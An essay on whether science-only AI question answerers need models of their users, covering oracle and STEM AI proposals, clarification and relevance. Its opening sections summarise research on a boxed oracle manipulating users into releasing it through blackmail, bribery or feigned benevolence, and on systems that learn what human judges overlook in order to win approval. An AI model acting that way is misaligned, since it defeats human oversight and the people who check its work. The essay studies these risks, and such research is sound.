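# Whether answering scientific questions well requires a model of the questioner and of the setting in which the answer is used

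## Science-only question answerers and the case for keeping people out of them

A science-only system is an AI that its developers train and use only for questions in science, mathematics and engineering. It might predict how a protein folds, search for the proof of a theorem or estimate the strength of an alloy, but it would not write advertisements or advise a voter. In AI safety research, some designers hope such a system could provide much of what people want from very capable AI, such as new medicines and materials, while knowing little about the people around it.

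That hope is hard to fulfil in practice because people ask scientific questions in shorthand and seldom say what they need the answer for. A colleague who answers well uses what she knows about the asker, the field and the occasion to fill in the rest. A machine without that knowledge may correctly answer a different question from the one the asker had, unless something else can substitute for the knowledge.

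A related and older idea is the oracle. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on how to use and control such systems, describes an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. This limits how the system acts, whereas a science-only system is limited in its subject matter. An oracle may therefore answer questions about elections or marriages, and a science-only system may run laboratory equipment without answering anybody. A science-only oracle has both limits.

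Confining a system to answering questions does not make it harmless. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a system in a perfect box, which can affect the world only through what its users read. They model it as a reward-maximising agent that picks one output from a list. They assume that at least one of these outputs would eventually lead the users to release the system. Release brings the highest reward, so a sufficiently intelligent oracle picks that output. It could persuade the users through feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, or answers whose effects on the world indirectly lead to release. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so that a design that is safe under it should also be safe against weaker systems.

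Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedies change what the system is rewarded for or shorten the list of answers it may give. Other designers would withhold knowledge about people from the system. There may be a message that would persuade a given reader to do something foolish, but a system without a detailed model of that reader would have trouble finding it.

Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an early version of this proposal called a "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands material objects and technology very well but models minds only through an approved class of simple models. According to the entry, this restriction would help prevent the AI from manipulating its programmers, among other problems. It would require, among other things, a reliable way to detect every attempt by the system to model a human, even when it is modelling something that humans have only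 partly affected. This would be difficult because humans have affected most objects a scientist asks about. The entry also allows for a possible exception that would give the system a somewhat better model of its programmers' intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the page that the concept seemed so unlikely to become relevant that it wasn't worth attention while more urgent work remained.

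### The STEM AI proposal

The best-known statement of the science-only idea is in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls it STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internals, to check that it is not reasoning about anything outside those problems.

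Hubinger thinks the main benefit is that a model without complex models of human behaviour could not trick people nearly as much as one that had them. A less obvious benefit, he adds, is that leaving people out could make it easier to keep the system from pursuing its own aims, because modelling an agent, such as a human, may make a model more likely to become agent-like itself. The restriction might also limit a model's usefulness less than it seems to. Problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology don't appear to involve people, and Hubinger thinks solving them could bring larger economic gains than those from any other form of advanced AI.

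Hubinger's objections are at least as weighty. He expects that, in the limit of very strong optimisation, the best-performing STEM AI would have instrumental goals that set it against humans, so the proposal's safety depends on preventing that kind of optimisation in practice. The sandbox does not guarantee this, because a model that considers only things inside its sandbox could still, while solving a problem, create another model that considers things outside it. Hubinger suggests either preventing the model from running any internal optimisation or ensuring that any optimisation it does run is short-sighted, meaning that it ignores the later consequences of an output.

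Hubinger also notes that confining the system to STEM problems could massively limit its applications. He is particularly worried that researchers could not use a STEM AI to help align later AI systems with human wishes, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans. It might therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without matching progress on safety.

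The proposal is unclear about what "not thinking about humans" covers. Hubinger counts curing major illnesses among the possible benefits, which seems to require knowledge of human bodies. Arbital's version avoids this problem by restricting only models of minds. A workable science-only system would probably have to do something similar, allowing knowledge of human physiology but not psychology.

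### Judges the system does not know

Hubinger refers readers to *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and MIRI and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, for the fuller case against modelling people. Kumar and Garrabrant make the point about manipulation too, but their first argument is about how much people can learn by checking a system's work. That argument would hold even for a system with no goal of escaping.

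Suppose engineers ask an advanced AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. They first try it on invented city data, and it returns designs that look reasonable, with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think the engineers' trust in it for the real city should depend on whether it used a model of human judgement. If it didn't, a design that looks good to people probably looks good because it is good, but a system that used such a model may produce designs that look good partly because it has learned what people approve of.

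Suppose, for illustration, that half of all designs are good, and that the judges approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs they approve 45 good and 5 bad, so an approved design is good with probability 45/50, or 90%. Now suppose that the system has learned what its judges overlook, and they approve 60% of its bad designs. They then approve 45 good designs and 30 bad ones, and the probability falls to 45/75, or 60%. Their approval is now weaker evidence that a design is good, even though they are as careful as before and the share of good designs is unchanged.

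Kumar and Garrabrant put this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one thing from another. The more information a system's output shares with the process that judges it, the less independent the judgement is. They compare the system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material. The higher that student's score, the less we can infer from it about what the student knows.

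Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving people out does not remove the problem. When engineers reject a flawed design, repair the system and try again, over many rounds they select for systems whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this outer selection weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges directly. They also admit that the statement of a task may contain information about people. A transit system is for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever devised it.

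The argument applies less widely to scientific questions than the transit example suggests. Where somebody can check an answer without relying on opinion, by measuring the quantity or running a proof through a proof checker, approval matters less and so does the risk of gaming it. But much of an answer is hard to check this way, at least before a scientist acts on it, including the choice of assumptions, the stated uncertainty and what the answer leaves out. The reader's judgement is often the only check on these parts, and the person who asked the question is usually the one who judges the answer.

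### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed this with Garrabrant in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). In his summary of the conversation, Shah accepts that a system that never learned much about people is further from manipulating them. His main counterargument is that keeping knowledge of people out of the system also rules out human oversight of how it thinks, and that such oversight could plausibly make it much safer.

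The argument depends on the difference between two kinds of feedback. A trainer can reward results alone, such as whether a predicted structure matched the measured one, and this feedback can contain almost no information about people. A trainer can also judge the process, approving some ways of reasoning and discouraging others. Unless there is some neat, human-independent account of good reasoning, those judgements will contain a lot of information about the people who make them, and the system is likely to pick it up. Shah had not appreciated this point before the conversation. Training without process feedback has its own risk, because it may produce a system that reaches right answers by methods nobody understands. Garrabrant called these two different kinds of risk and did not claim to know which is worse.

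Shah also objected to treating the matter as all or nothing. He proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people, and argued that a system's place on it depends mainly on the task and less on the source of the feedback. Judging the process might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, a figure he said he had made up, but it would add perhaps one per cent to a sales or marketing system, which has to model people anyway. He therefore favours steering AI towards physics and engineering, though he expects such systems to contain some information about their overseers.

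Shah thought a system could almost certainly do superhuman scientific work on particular tasks without learning from people, and pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. He would bet against it for scientific reasoning in general, because learning to reason from humans seems so much easier than rediscovering reasoning from scratch. He also thought the safety advantage might not last. A science-only system somewhat smarter than people might be the safer choice, but a vastly more capable one with goals of its own could have reason to seek resources, and could then learn about people very quickly.

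Garrabrant had come to rely mainly on a different argument, about what inspectors could detect. They may one day be able to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people, but he is much less hopeful that they could tell innocent thinking about people from the manipulative kind. He would therefore put the boundary between physics and people, where it is easier to see. If he is right, even a small, well-meant allowance for modelling the questioner moves the boundary to a place that is harder to inspect.

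Shah's reply is a strong argument against a complete ban on human information, but a weaker one against a ban on knowledge of the person asking. The people who oversee training are rarely the people who later ask the questions, and a system could learn a lot about how chemists reason without learning anything about the particular chemist who is using it.

### Four kinds of knowledge

This leaves open how a science-only system would get a usable question. STEM AI starts from abstract problems that have already been stated. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that either humans or systems that do not model humans would first have to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that make no reference to people. Two of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs face the same difficulty. One accepts only questions that users can specify carefully and fully. For the other, they suggest that a sufficiently intelligent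 oracle could work out what its users want without being told, and could answer many subtle questions if it knew enough about those users and their future reactions. The second design is more convenient, but it brings back the knowledge of people that the science-only design was meant to exclude.

*Dreams of Friendliness*, an older essay on the oracle idea, observes that a question answerer has to select its answer from all possible responses. Facts about the world rule out most of them. Choosing among the rest requires something else, which four kinds of knowledge could supply.

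A shared convention is a scientific community's default rule for reading or reporting, which the system applies to every questioner. A population model is an estimate of what questioners in general mean and need, and it contains no information about the particular questioner. It changes as questioners' habits change, whereas a convention changes only when the community revises it. An individual user model is what the system infers about the particular person or organisation asking. Situational awareness, which researchers have begun to measure in language models, is a system's knowledge of what it is, where it is deployed, who reads its output and what consequences that output has.

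All four concern the use of knowledge to shape an answer, which is separate from having knowledge about people as a subject. A system may contain everything in a textbook of human physiology or psychology and still give every questioner the same reply. A system whose training included no psychology might still infer from a question's Fahrenheit temperatures that the asker is probably American, and choose its units accordingly. Whether a subject is in the training data therefore does not determine whether the system will model its questioners.

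A chemist might send a drawing of a molecule and ask, "What is the solubility of this compound?" Solubility is the amount of a substance that a given quantity of liquid can dissolve. It depends on the liquid, the temperature and the form of the solid, and for many compounds on acidity as well, but the chemist has mentioned none of these. A system could follow a shared convention and assume water at about 25 °C. With a population model, it might infer that the chemist probably develops medicines, as most people who send in molecules of this type do, and so needs the value at the acidity of blood. With an individual user model, it could use the chemist's earlier questions about purifying the compound with ethanol to conclude that the useful figures are its solubilities in hot and in cold ethanol. With situational awareness, it would determine whether a person will read the number and can query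 it, or whether a dispensing robot will act on it at once. These readings could produce quite different correct answers for the same molecule.

The four kinds of knowledge differ in how much they threaten the independent check. A rule about water at 25 °C reveals almost nothing about what a given reader would fail to notice. A system with a population model could learn what satisfies the average reader, and one with a detailed model of an individual user could learn what satisfies that user. A system with situational awareness could tell whether anyone is checking at all. So it matters a good deal which of the four kinds a good answer needs, and whether they are needed when the question is interpreted, when the answer is computed, or when somebody decides whether to release the result to people who will act on it.

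## Working out which question was meant

A chemist who asks a question-answering system for "the solubility" of a compound knows what she needs the number for, but she hasn't told the system. Librarians had this problem long before such systems existed. In the 1960s Robert Taylor, who directed the Center for the Information Sciences at Lehigh University, taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians at companies and government agencies to learn how one person finds out what another wants when the other cannot describe it.

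*Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1967) distinguishes four levels of a person's need for information. The visceral need may be only a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words. The conscious need is a rambling mental description, and the formalized need is a clear statement of the question. The compromised need is the question the person finally asks, reshaped to fit what they think the library can provide. People who don't know the librarian well tend to start with the compromised version. One request for an address in a directory turned into a search on molds, and a person who wanted to verify a place name turned out to need information on rat repellents.

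According to Taylor, librarians try to find out five things: the subject, the purpose, the person's background, how the request fits the library's files, and what sort of answer the person will accept. He thinks the purpose is probably the most important. People often can't define what they want but can explain why they want it.

Of the five kinds of information Taylor describes, only the subject and the files require no knowledge of the person asking. But the librarians usually learned a visitor's purpose by asking. Knowing a regular visitor saved them time, and one interviewee said that strangers were harder to help, but this doesn't show that librarians must know someone beforehand to help them. The evidence is also thin, because Taylor thanks only about ten interviewees by name and gives no counts, and nobody checked whether the visitors got better answers.

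### How probable each reading is

A listener can treat the meaning of a question as an unknown and estimate it from the words. Call each complete version of what the person might want a reading. Bayes' rule then gives

P(reading | words) ∝ P(words | reading) × P(reading)

The first factor on the right is the probability that a person who meant that reading would use those words. The second is how common the reading is among people who might be asking. The listener multiplies the two factors for every reading, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

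Suppose the chemist's question could mean only the solubility in plain water at 25 °C or the solubility at the acidity of blood. Of the people who send in molecules of this type, 40% want the plain-water value and 60% want the blood value. Those who want the plain-water value leave the liquid unstated 70% of the time, because they take water as the default, while those who want the blood value leave it unstated only 20% of the time. So 28% of all askers (0.4 × 0.7) want the plain-water value and don't name the liquid, and 12% (0.6 × 0.2) want the blood value and don't name it. When the liquid is unstated, the probability that the asker wants the plain-water value is therefore 0.28/0.40, or 0.7, and the probability for blood is 0.3. Plain water is the better guess even though most of these people want the blood value, because those who want the blood value usually say so.

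The better people know the convention that "solubility" means solubility in water at 25 °C, the more reliably they will specify when they want something else. If only 2% of the people who wanted the blood value forgot to say so, the probability that an unqualified question meant plain water would rise to about 96%, and the system would hardly need to know how common each need is.

A population model estimates what share of people want each thing and how people generally phrase it. An individual user model replaces both with estimates for one person. If this chemist has spent the week asking about tablets, the system might give the blood reading a 97% probability before she writes anything. Her bare question would then lower that to about 90%, so the blood reading would still be the best guess.

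Situational awareness can help a system work out which question was meant. A system that knows it is running inside a drug company can consider what that company's chemists would usually mean by the question. People also word their questions to fit what they think the listener can do (Taylor calls the result the "compromised need"), so a system would interpret them better if it knew what they thought it was.

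In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) build an AI assistant called REVOIR on the same rule, with one more factor for each message the user sends. Nobody can list every possible intention, so a language model proposes a few (five in one experiment) and scores how well each fits the conversation. The researchers use these scores instead of a language model's raw probabilities, which change with irrelevant details such as typos and text length.

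The rule is limited because it can only rank readings that are on the list. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the answers a question allows from those a particular model can give. Their example is "who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model with information about only one film has no second reading to rank.

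Tang and colleagues find out which answers a model has available by having it list the possible answers several times. The model then writes a more specific question for each answer and answers that question afresh. An answer stays on the list if the model reliably gives it again. In a test of GPT-5.5 on 1,000 ambiguous general-knowledge questions, this method recovered the exact set of answers the model could give only about 20% of the time. Faulty reference answers probably account for part of the shortfall. Larger models had more of the valid answers available, though even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

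A system can list the possible readings of a scientific question mostly from knowledge of the subject, but it needs knowledge of people to estimate how probable each reading is.

### What each procedure costs

A system can apply a convention, answer every plausible reading of the question, ask which one the person meant, or infer it from what it knows about the person. These options can be compared using made-up penalties of 5 points for answering the wrong reading, 1 point for asking, because it takes up the questioner's time, and 0.25 points for each reading an answer covers beyond the first.

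With the two readings above, always assuming plain water gives an average loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Asking gives a loss of 1, and listing both values gives 0.25. Suppose a model of the individual user cuts the chance of a wrong reading to 10%, for an average loss of 0.5. That is better than asking but twice the loss from listing both values, so the system gains nothing by modeling the chemist.

The result changes if the chemist could have meant any of twelve equally probable combinations of liquid, temperature and solid form. Listing all twelve carries a penalty of 11 × 0.25 = 2.75, which is more than the penalty for asking. A user model that was still wrong only 10% of the time would now have the lowest penalty of the four.

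| Procedure | Two readings (0.7 and 0.3) | Twelve equally probable readings |
|---|---|---|
| Assume one reading | 1.50 | 4.58 |
| Answer every reading | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Ask back | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infer from the person, with 10% error | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 0.50 in the last column is an optimistic estimate for the user model. To achieve it, the system would have to cut its error from 92% to 10%, rather than from 30% to 10% as when there are two readings. It would need to know much more about the chemist, and detailed knowledge of the person who judges the answer weakens her judgement as a check.

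Asking can be less reliable than it is in the table, because people sometimes misunderstand questions and give wrong replies. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised AI agents, proves that an agent choosing between two options should ask only when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the chance that the reply is wrong plus the cost of asking, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. With the costs given above, asking costs 20% as much as an error. If 5% of replies were wrong, the system should therefore ask only when its best guess has more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

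An answerer can also shorten a long list of readings without any information about the particular questioner. Adding a reading to the answer reduces the expected loss by 5 times the reading's probability but also adds 0.25, so any reading with a probability below 0.05 isn't worth including. If three of the twelve readings had a combined probability of 0.95, covering only those three would give an expected loss of 0.75, with 0.5 from the two additional readings and 0.25 from the remaining risk. This is less than the loss from asking.

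Readings of a question that lead to the same answer can share one entry. The solubility of a compound that neither gains nor loses protons hardly depends on acidity, so the system could compute the solubility under each reading and report a single number. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents based on a similar idea. A solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision, and the test includes, as controls, facts that make no difference. A system using this approach decides what to ask by computing and comparing answers, which for many scientific questions requires no psychology.

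Relying on a convention can also do much less harm than the table suggests if the answer states the convention. A chemist who wanted something else can see the words "in water at 25 °C" and ask again. If the penalty for a wrong assumption is then 1 instead of 5, the expected penalty for assuming plain water is only 0.3 with two readings. With twelve readings, the expected penalty for assuming any one of them is about 0.92, slightly less than for asking everybody. But this works only if a person reads the answer and notices the mismatch, whereas a dispensing robot would use the wrong number.

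People seem to make similar trade-offs. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) put 125 participants in situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. The bar had either four or eight drinks, half of one kind, such as cocktails, and half of another, such as soft drinks. Participants were told either that customers were equally likely to want each kind or that they almost certainly wanted one of them. When the customer's wishes were uncertain, participants were more inclined to list everything if there were few drinks and to ask what the customer wanted if there were many. When there were many drinks and the customer almost certainly wanted one kind, they more often named only that kind.

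The researchers explain this through expected regret, the amount an agent stands to lose on average by acting now instead of with full information. For the best available action r*, it is

expected regret = Σ P(goal) × [best possible payoff for that goal − payoff of r* for that goal]

In their model, the probability of asking back rises with this quantity. Short lists keep it low because a complete answer takes little effort and suits everybody. Knowing what customers in general wanted was enough for the participants to adjust their behaviour sensibly, even though they knew nothing about the individual customer.

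Their second experiment, in which about 120 people rated how they would respond to instructions such as fetching a pot from a kitchen cabinet, gave less tidy results. Ratings for asking for clarification rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale when the instruction became ambiguous, but greater ambiguity, such as a third cabinet, did not raise them further. More serious consequences of a mistake added only about 4.5 points. So people may decide to ask partly because there is some doubt, without weighing how much.

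Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have AI agents make the comparison explicitly. For each question it might ask, the agent predicts the possible replies and works out how good its best action would be after each of them:

value of a question = Σ P(reply) × (value of the best action after that reply) − value of the best action now

The agent asks only if the gain from asking exceeds the penalty for asking. In the two-reading solubility example, where the penalty is 1, an agent that could only guess should ask because it would gain 1.5, but one that could also list both values should not, because it would gain only 0.25. Designers who allow only one answer per question will therefore make a system ask more often, or make knowledge of its users look more valuable than it is. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation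 and online shopping, and in 18 of 20 conditions it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative.

### What language models do with unclear questions

The modern experiments build largely on AmbigQA, a dataset that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2020. They started from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into a search engine. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports that Min and colleagues found more than half of these questions underspecified, with several plausible answers. Su and Cardie sampled 1,000 items from AmbigQA and found 575 ambiguous, with an average of about 4.3 more specific questions behind each. Under the illustrative values above, the burden of answering all of these would be about 0.8 per original question, a little less than that of asking back.

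Su and Cardie tested ten language models on their sample, none newer than GPT-4.1. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also labelled many unambiguous questions as ambiguous. When given only the question, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and did so even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers that look helpful more than admissions of doubt.

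This problem doesn't seem to have gone away on its own in newer models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous general-knowledge questions and found that it asked for very few clarifications when its reasoning effort was set above low. Their own assistant, REVOIR, got more answers right by estimating the value of each clarifying question before asking it. Methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate when the first answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When a simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections. This supports giving an answer with its assumption stated and letting the reader object.

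In another of their experiments, a simulated household assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. For users it had never encountered, it satisfied 49.5% of preferences with no examples and 56.0% when given other people's preferences as examples. For users whose own profiles were among the examples, the figure rose from 51.5% to 58.8%. This gain was only slightly larger, though the assistant presumably still had to work out which profile was theirs. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing what people tend to want. However, breakfast preferences may vary in quite different ways from people's purposes in asking scientific questions.

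*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for a science-only system. The researchers collected complete problems in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations, then altered them by hand. They removed information that a responsible assistant should request in 570 cases and inserted a contradiction in 572. A language model could ask one question per turn, for up to 11 turns, before writing out the finished problem. A second model played the user and answered from the hidden original. The tested models had instructions to look for gaps and conflicts, so the results show how they behave when warned in advance.

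GPT-5.2 did best with missing information, but it completed only 52.7% of the cases by clarifying every gap with the user. The abstract gives this figure for fluid mechanics alone, but the detailed results put the best score there at 29.8%, compared with 68.5% in materials science and 72.1% for differential equations. Gemini 2.5 Pro openly resolved 82.7% of contradictions, compared with 56.0% for GPT-5.2. The scores for open clarification are somewhat uncertain, because the grading model agreed with human graders about it in only 71.2% of a sample of 80 cases.

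Skill at clarifying everyday requests carried over poorly to science. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 86.1% of a set of ambiguous everyday requests, but only 18.2% of the fluid mechanics problems with missing information. All five models most often missed the numerical method and the choice of solver, followed by assumptions about the governing physics. A request to simulate flow past a cylinder, for instance, needs a Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity and largely determines whether the flow is smooth or turbulent. A model that makes up this number may correctly simulate a different kind of flow from the one the user meant.

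These are mostly gaps in scientific judgement about what a problem needs, and a system could close them without learning anything about its users. The researchers also found many cases where a model correctly repaired a flawed problem without saying so. Across the five models, these silent repairs accounted for an average of 8.2 percentage points in the cases with missing information and 14.7 in those with contradictions. In one group of contradictory problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right specification 31.5% of the time and never raised the conflict with the user. Somasekharan and colleagues treat this as a threat to reproducibility, since nobody can check an unstated assumption. Requiring every answer to state its assumptions would remove much of this danger, and the rule would be the same for every user.

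The simulated users in these experiments are easier to help than Taylor's library visitors. They have a complete specification or a fixed set of preferences, and they reveal the relevant part when the model asks. A person with only a vague dissatisfaction can't do that. We can therefore learn a lot from the results about recovering details the user already knows, but very little about helping someone discover what they need.

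### Weighing every reading of a safety rule

Safety instructions are ambiguous too, and misreading them can do far more harm than giving a wrong solubility. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they worry that a powerful AI agent could pursue a reading of its instructions that nobody intended. The more computing power the agent has for planning, the more damage a small ambiguity could do.

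Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that an answer or an interpretation is true. Its designers also want to use it as a guardrail for other systems, where it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if this exceeds a set tolerance. Applied to an ambiguous safety specification, this means weighing all of its plausible interpretations instead of settling on one:

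P(violation) = Σ P(interpretation) × P(violation | interpretation)

Suppose a rule forbids releasing toxic substances into a river, and there is an 80% chance that "toxic" was meant as toxic to people and a 20% chance that it was meant as toxic to any living thing. A factory's control system proposes a discharge with a 0.1% chance of harming people and a 50% chance of killing fish. The probability of a violation is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 10%. With a tolerance of 1%, the guardrail would block the discharge, whereas a guardrail that used only the most probable interpretation would allow it.

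For ordinary questions, the probabilities are just as useful, but adding the weighted results together usually isn't. If the compound's solubility is 2 milligrams per millilitre in plain water and 40 at the pH of blood, weighting them by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 13.4, which isn't the solubility in either. The system has to keep the two values separate and label them.

A guardrail also has a cautious option, because blocking a doubtful action is often safe. But declining to answer a doubtful question leaves the chemist with nothing, and requiring an answer acceptable under every reading would rule out most useful answers. That requirement makes more sense when a machine acts on the result directly. For example, a robot dissolving a sample could use enough liquid to dissolve it at either solubility, if the extra liquid does no harm.

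The two cases also differ in where the probabilities come from. A safety specification has a few authors, who can explain what they meant and revise the text, while scientific questions may come from thousands of strangers. Estimating what strangers mean requires knowing how people use words. Bengio and colleagues allow Scientist AI to have this knowledge, since they argue that a system can model agents, including humans, without being an agent itself. A stricter science-only system that lacked this knowledge could still list the possible readings of a question and compute an answer to each, but it would have to get the probabilities of those readings from a convention or from statistics its designers had compiled in advance.

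## Choosing what to put in the answer

Suppose the chemist has made clear that she wants the solubility of her compound in plain water at 25 °C, and the system has calculated it as 2 milligrams per millilitre. The system could give only that figure, or it could add that the compound slowly decomposes in water, that the figure may be off by 20%, that another crystal form dissolves faster, or that traces of a leftover solvent would raise the value. All of these additions could be true, but an answer containing every true statement about the compound would be useless.

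The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how people choose what to say. He argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he set out these expectations as maxims. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (2026) rewrites the maxims as statements about an answer and uses language models to judge whether the answer violates them. To meet the maxim of quantity, an answer must be as informative as the context requires and no more informative than that. To meet the maxim of relevance, it must be relevant in context.

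Listeners rely on the maxims to fill in what a speaker leaves out. Robert van Rooy discusses an example of Grice's in *Relevance of Communicative acts*. A driver standing beside a car that obviously won't move says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver assumes that the garage is open and has petrol, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. If the passer-by knew that the garage was closed, he would have misled the driver with a true sentence. Likewise, a chemist who receives a number and nothing else will probably assume that she can use it in the ordinary way.

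The maxims don't determine how much information a context requires, though. For that we need to know what the information is for.

### Relevance as help with a decision

Van Rooy, a linguist at the University of Amsterdam, supplied a way to measure this. People want one piece of information rather than another, he argues in *Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems* (2003), because they face a decision and only some information would help them make it. A useful answer is one that improves the decision. The improvement can be measured much as Dong and colleagues' agents value a question, but for a single answer instead of an average over possible replies:

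value of an answer = expected payoff of the best action, given the answer − expected payoff, given the answer, of the action the person would otherwise have taken

A chemist might plan to dissolve 10 milligrams of a compound in 2 millilitres of water. If she learns that its solubility is 2 milligrams per millilitre, she can use 5 millilitres instead and avoid a failed experiment. Learning that the solubility is really 2.01 would not change what she does, so by this measure the extra precision has no value to her.

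The questioner's decision can also determine how complete an answer should be. A chemist who asks "Which solvents dissolve this compound?" needs just one name if she only wants to get the compound into solution. If she is choosing a liquid to rinse impurities off the crystals, she needs the whole list, because she has to avoid everything on it. Van Rooy argues in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions* that the apparent ambiguity in such questions disappears once we relate them to the questioner's decision problem.

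In *Utility, informativity and protocols*, van Rooy shows that under certain natural assumptions the usefulness of an answer reduces to how informative it is. Sometimes the ranking of answers by usefulness even matches the ranking by logical entailment, in which an answer that implies another ranks at least as high. A science-only system could produce that ranking without knowing anything about its questioners. But the ranking always favours the fuller answer, so the system would also have to consider the reader's time to decide when to stop adding facts.

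### A rule for including a fact

Suppose an answer could go to people with many different uses for it. The system should include a fact if

Σ P(use) × (gain from the fact in that use) > cost of reading the fact

Suppose, for illustration, that having to read one more sentence reduces an answer's value by 1 point. A warning that the compound decomposes in water matters in 5% of uses, such as storing the solution for a week, and prevents a loss of 40 points in those uses. Its expected benefit is 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, which is more than the 1 point lost by adding it, so it belongs in every answer. A note on how impurities affect the figure also prevents a loss of 40 points, but only in 1% of uses. Its expected benefit is 0.4 points, so the system should leave it out.

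The purity note becomes worth including if the system knows that the questioner is a manufacturer, for whom it might matter half the time. The note averts a loss of 40 points when it matters, so its expected value is then 20 points, while reading it uses up one point. The system needs much less certainty than this, because such a note is worth including whenever the probability that it matters is above 1/40, or 2.5%.

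We can work out how much a user model would add here. The table gives the average net gain per questioner from each way of presenting the two facts. A pointer is a short line, such as "effect of impurities", that the reader can open. Including one deducts 0.1 points from everyone, and those who open it also lose the full point for reading the fact.

| Presentation | Decomposition warning | Purity note |
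|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 |
| State it to everyone | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| State it only to those who need it | 1.95 | 0.39 |
| Pointer, opened by all who need it | 1.85 | 0.29 |
| Pointer, opened by half of those who need it | 0.88 | 0.10 |

Stating each fact only to the readers who need it requires perfect knowledge of what each one will do with the answer. It scores 1.34 points more than giving everyone the decomposition warning and leaving out the purity note. Of that gain, 0.95 points come from omitting the warning for the 95% of readers who don't need it, and only 0.39 come from including the purity note where it is needed.

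Pointers would recover most of this gain if people knew when to open them. A manufacturer probably knows that purity matters and will look for it. But a chemist who has never suspected that her compound decomposes has no reason to open a pointer about stability. If half the people who need that warning miss it, the system does better to state it in full to everyone. So the answer itself should include facts likely to surprise the reader, and it can use pointers for facts she would think to look for.

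The probabilities in the rule come from a population model of what people do with solubility figures. Designers could compile it from published procedures or accident reports, without studying anybody's psychology. But a fact's value also depends on the reader, because it is worth nothing to someone who already knows it. If 60% of the people for whom the warning matters already know about the decomposition, the warning's average value falls from 2 to 0.8, and the rule leaves it out. The beginners among them then lose 40 points each. Knowing whether a reader is a beginner would help, and a system can ask that in one question.

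The rule also becomes unreliable when a system applies it to each fact separately. Twenty warnings worth 2 points each would all pass, and the answer would open with a page of warnings that most people skip. Some would also overlap. A chemist who makes a fresh solution each morning because the compound decomposes in water gains little from a warning that it also decomposes in light. The system should therefore calculate the value of each fact given what the answer already contains, and raise the penalty for length as the answer grows.

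### Inferring the plan or checking the question

Programmers had to deal with this problem as soon as computers could take questions in ordinary English. Two systems from the late 1970s gave users information they hadn't asked for, and they relied on very different knowledge to do it.

Allen and Perrault's *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (1979) describes a program that plays a clerk at a railway station's information booth. When a traveller asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?", the literal answer is yes, but the program also infers the plan behind the question. The traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time, so he plausibly wants the clerk to know it and tell him, because he wants to know it himself. The program then searches this plan for obstacles, which are goals the traveller can't easily achieve without help. Knowing the departure time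 is one of these goals, so the program replies, "Yes, at 3:15."

The same question can serve a different plan. A parent leaving a child at the station might ask the child this and want only a yes. Allen and Perrault's program uses rules of thumb to choose between such interpretations. For example, it treats as less plausible any interpretation in which someone tries to bring about what they believe is already true.

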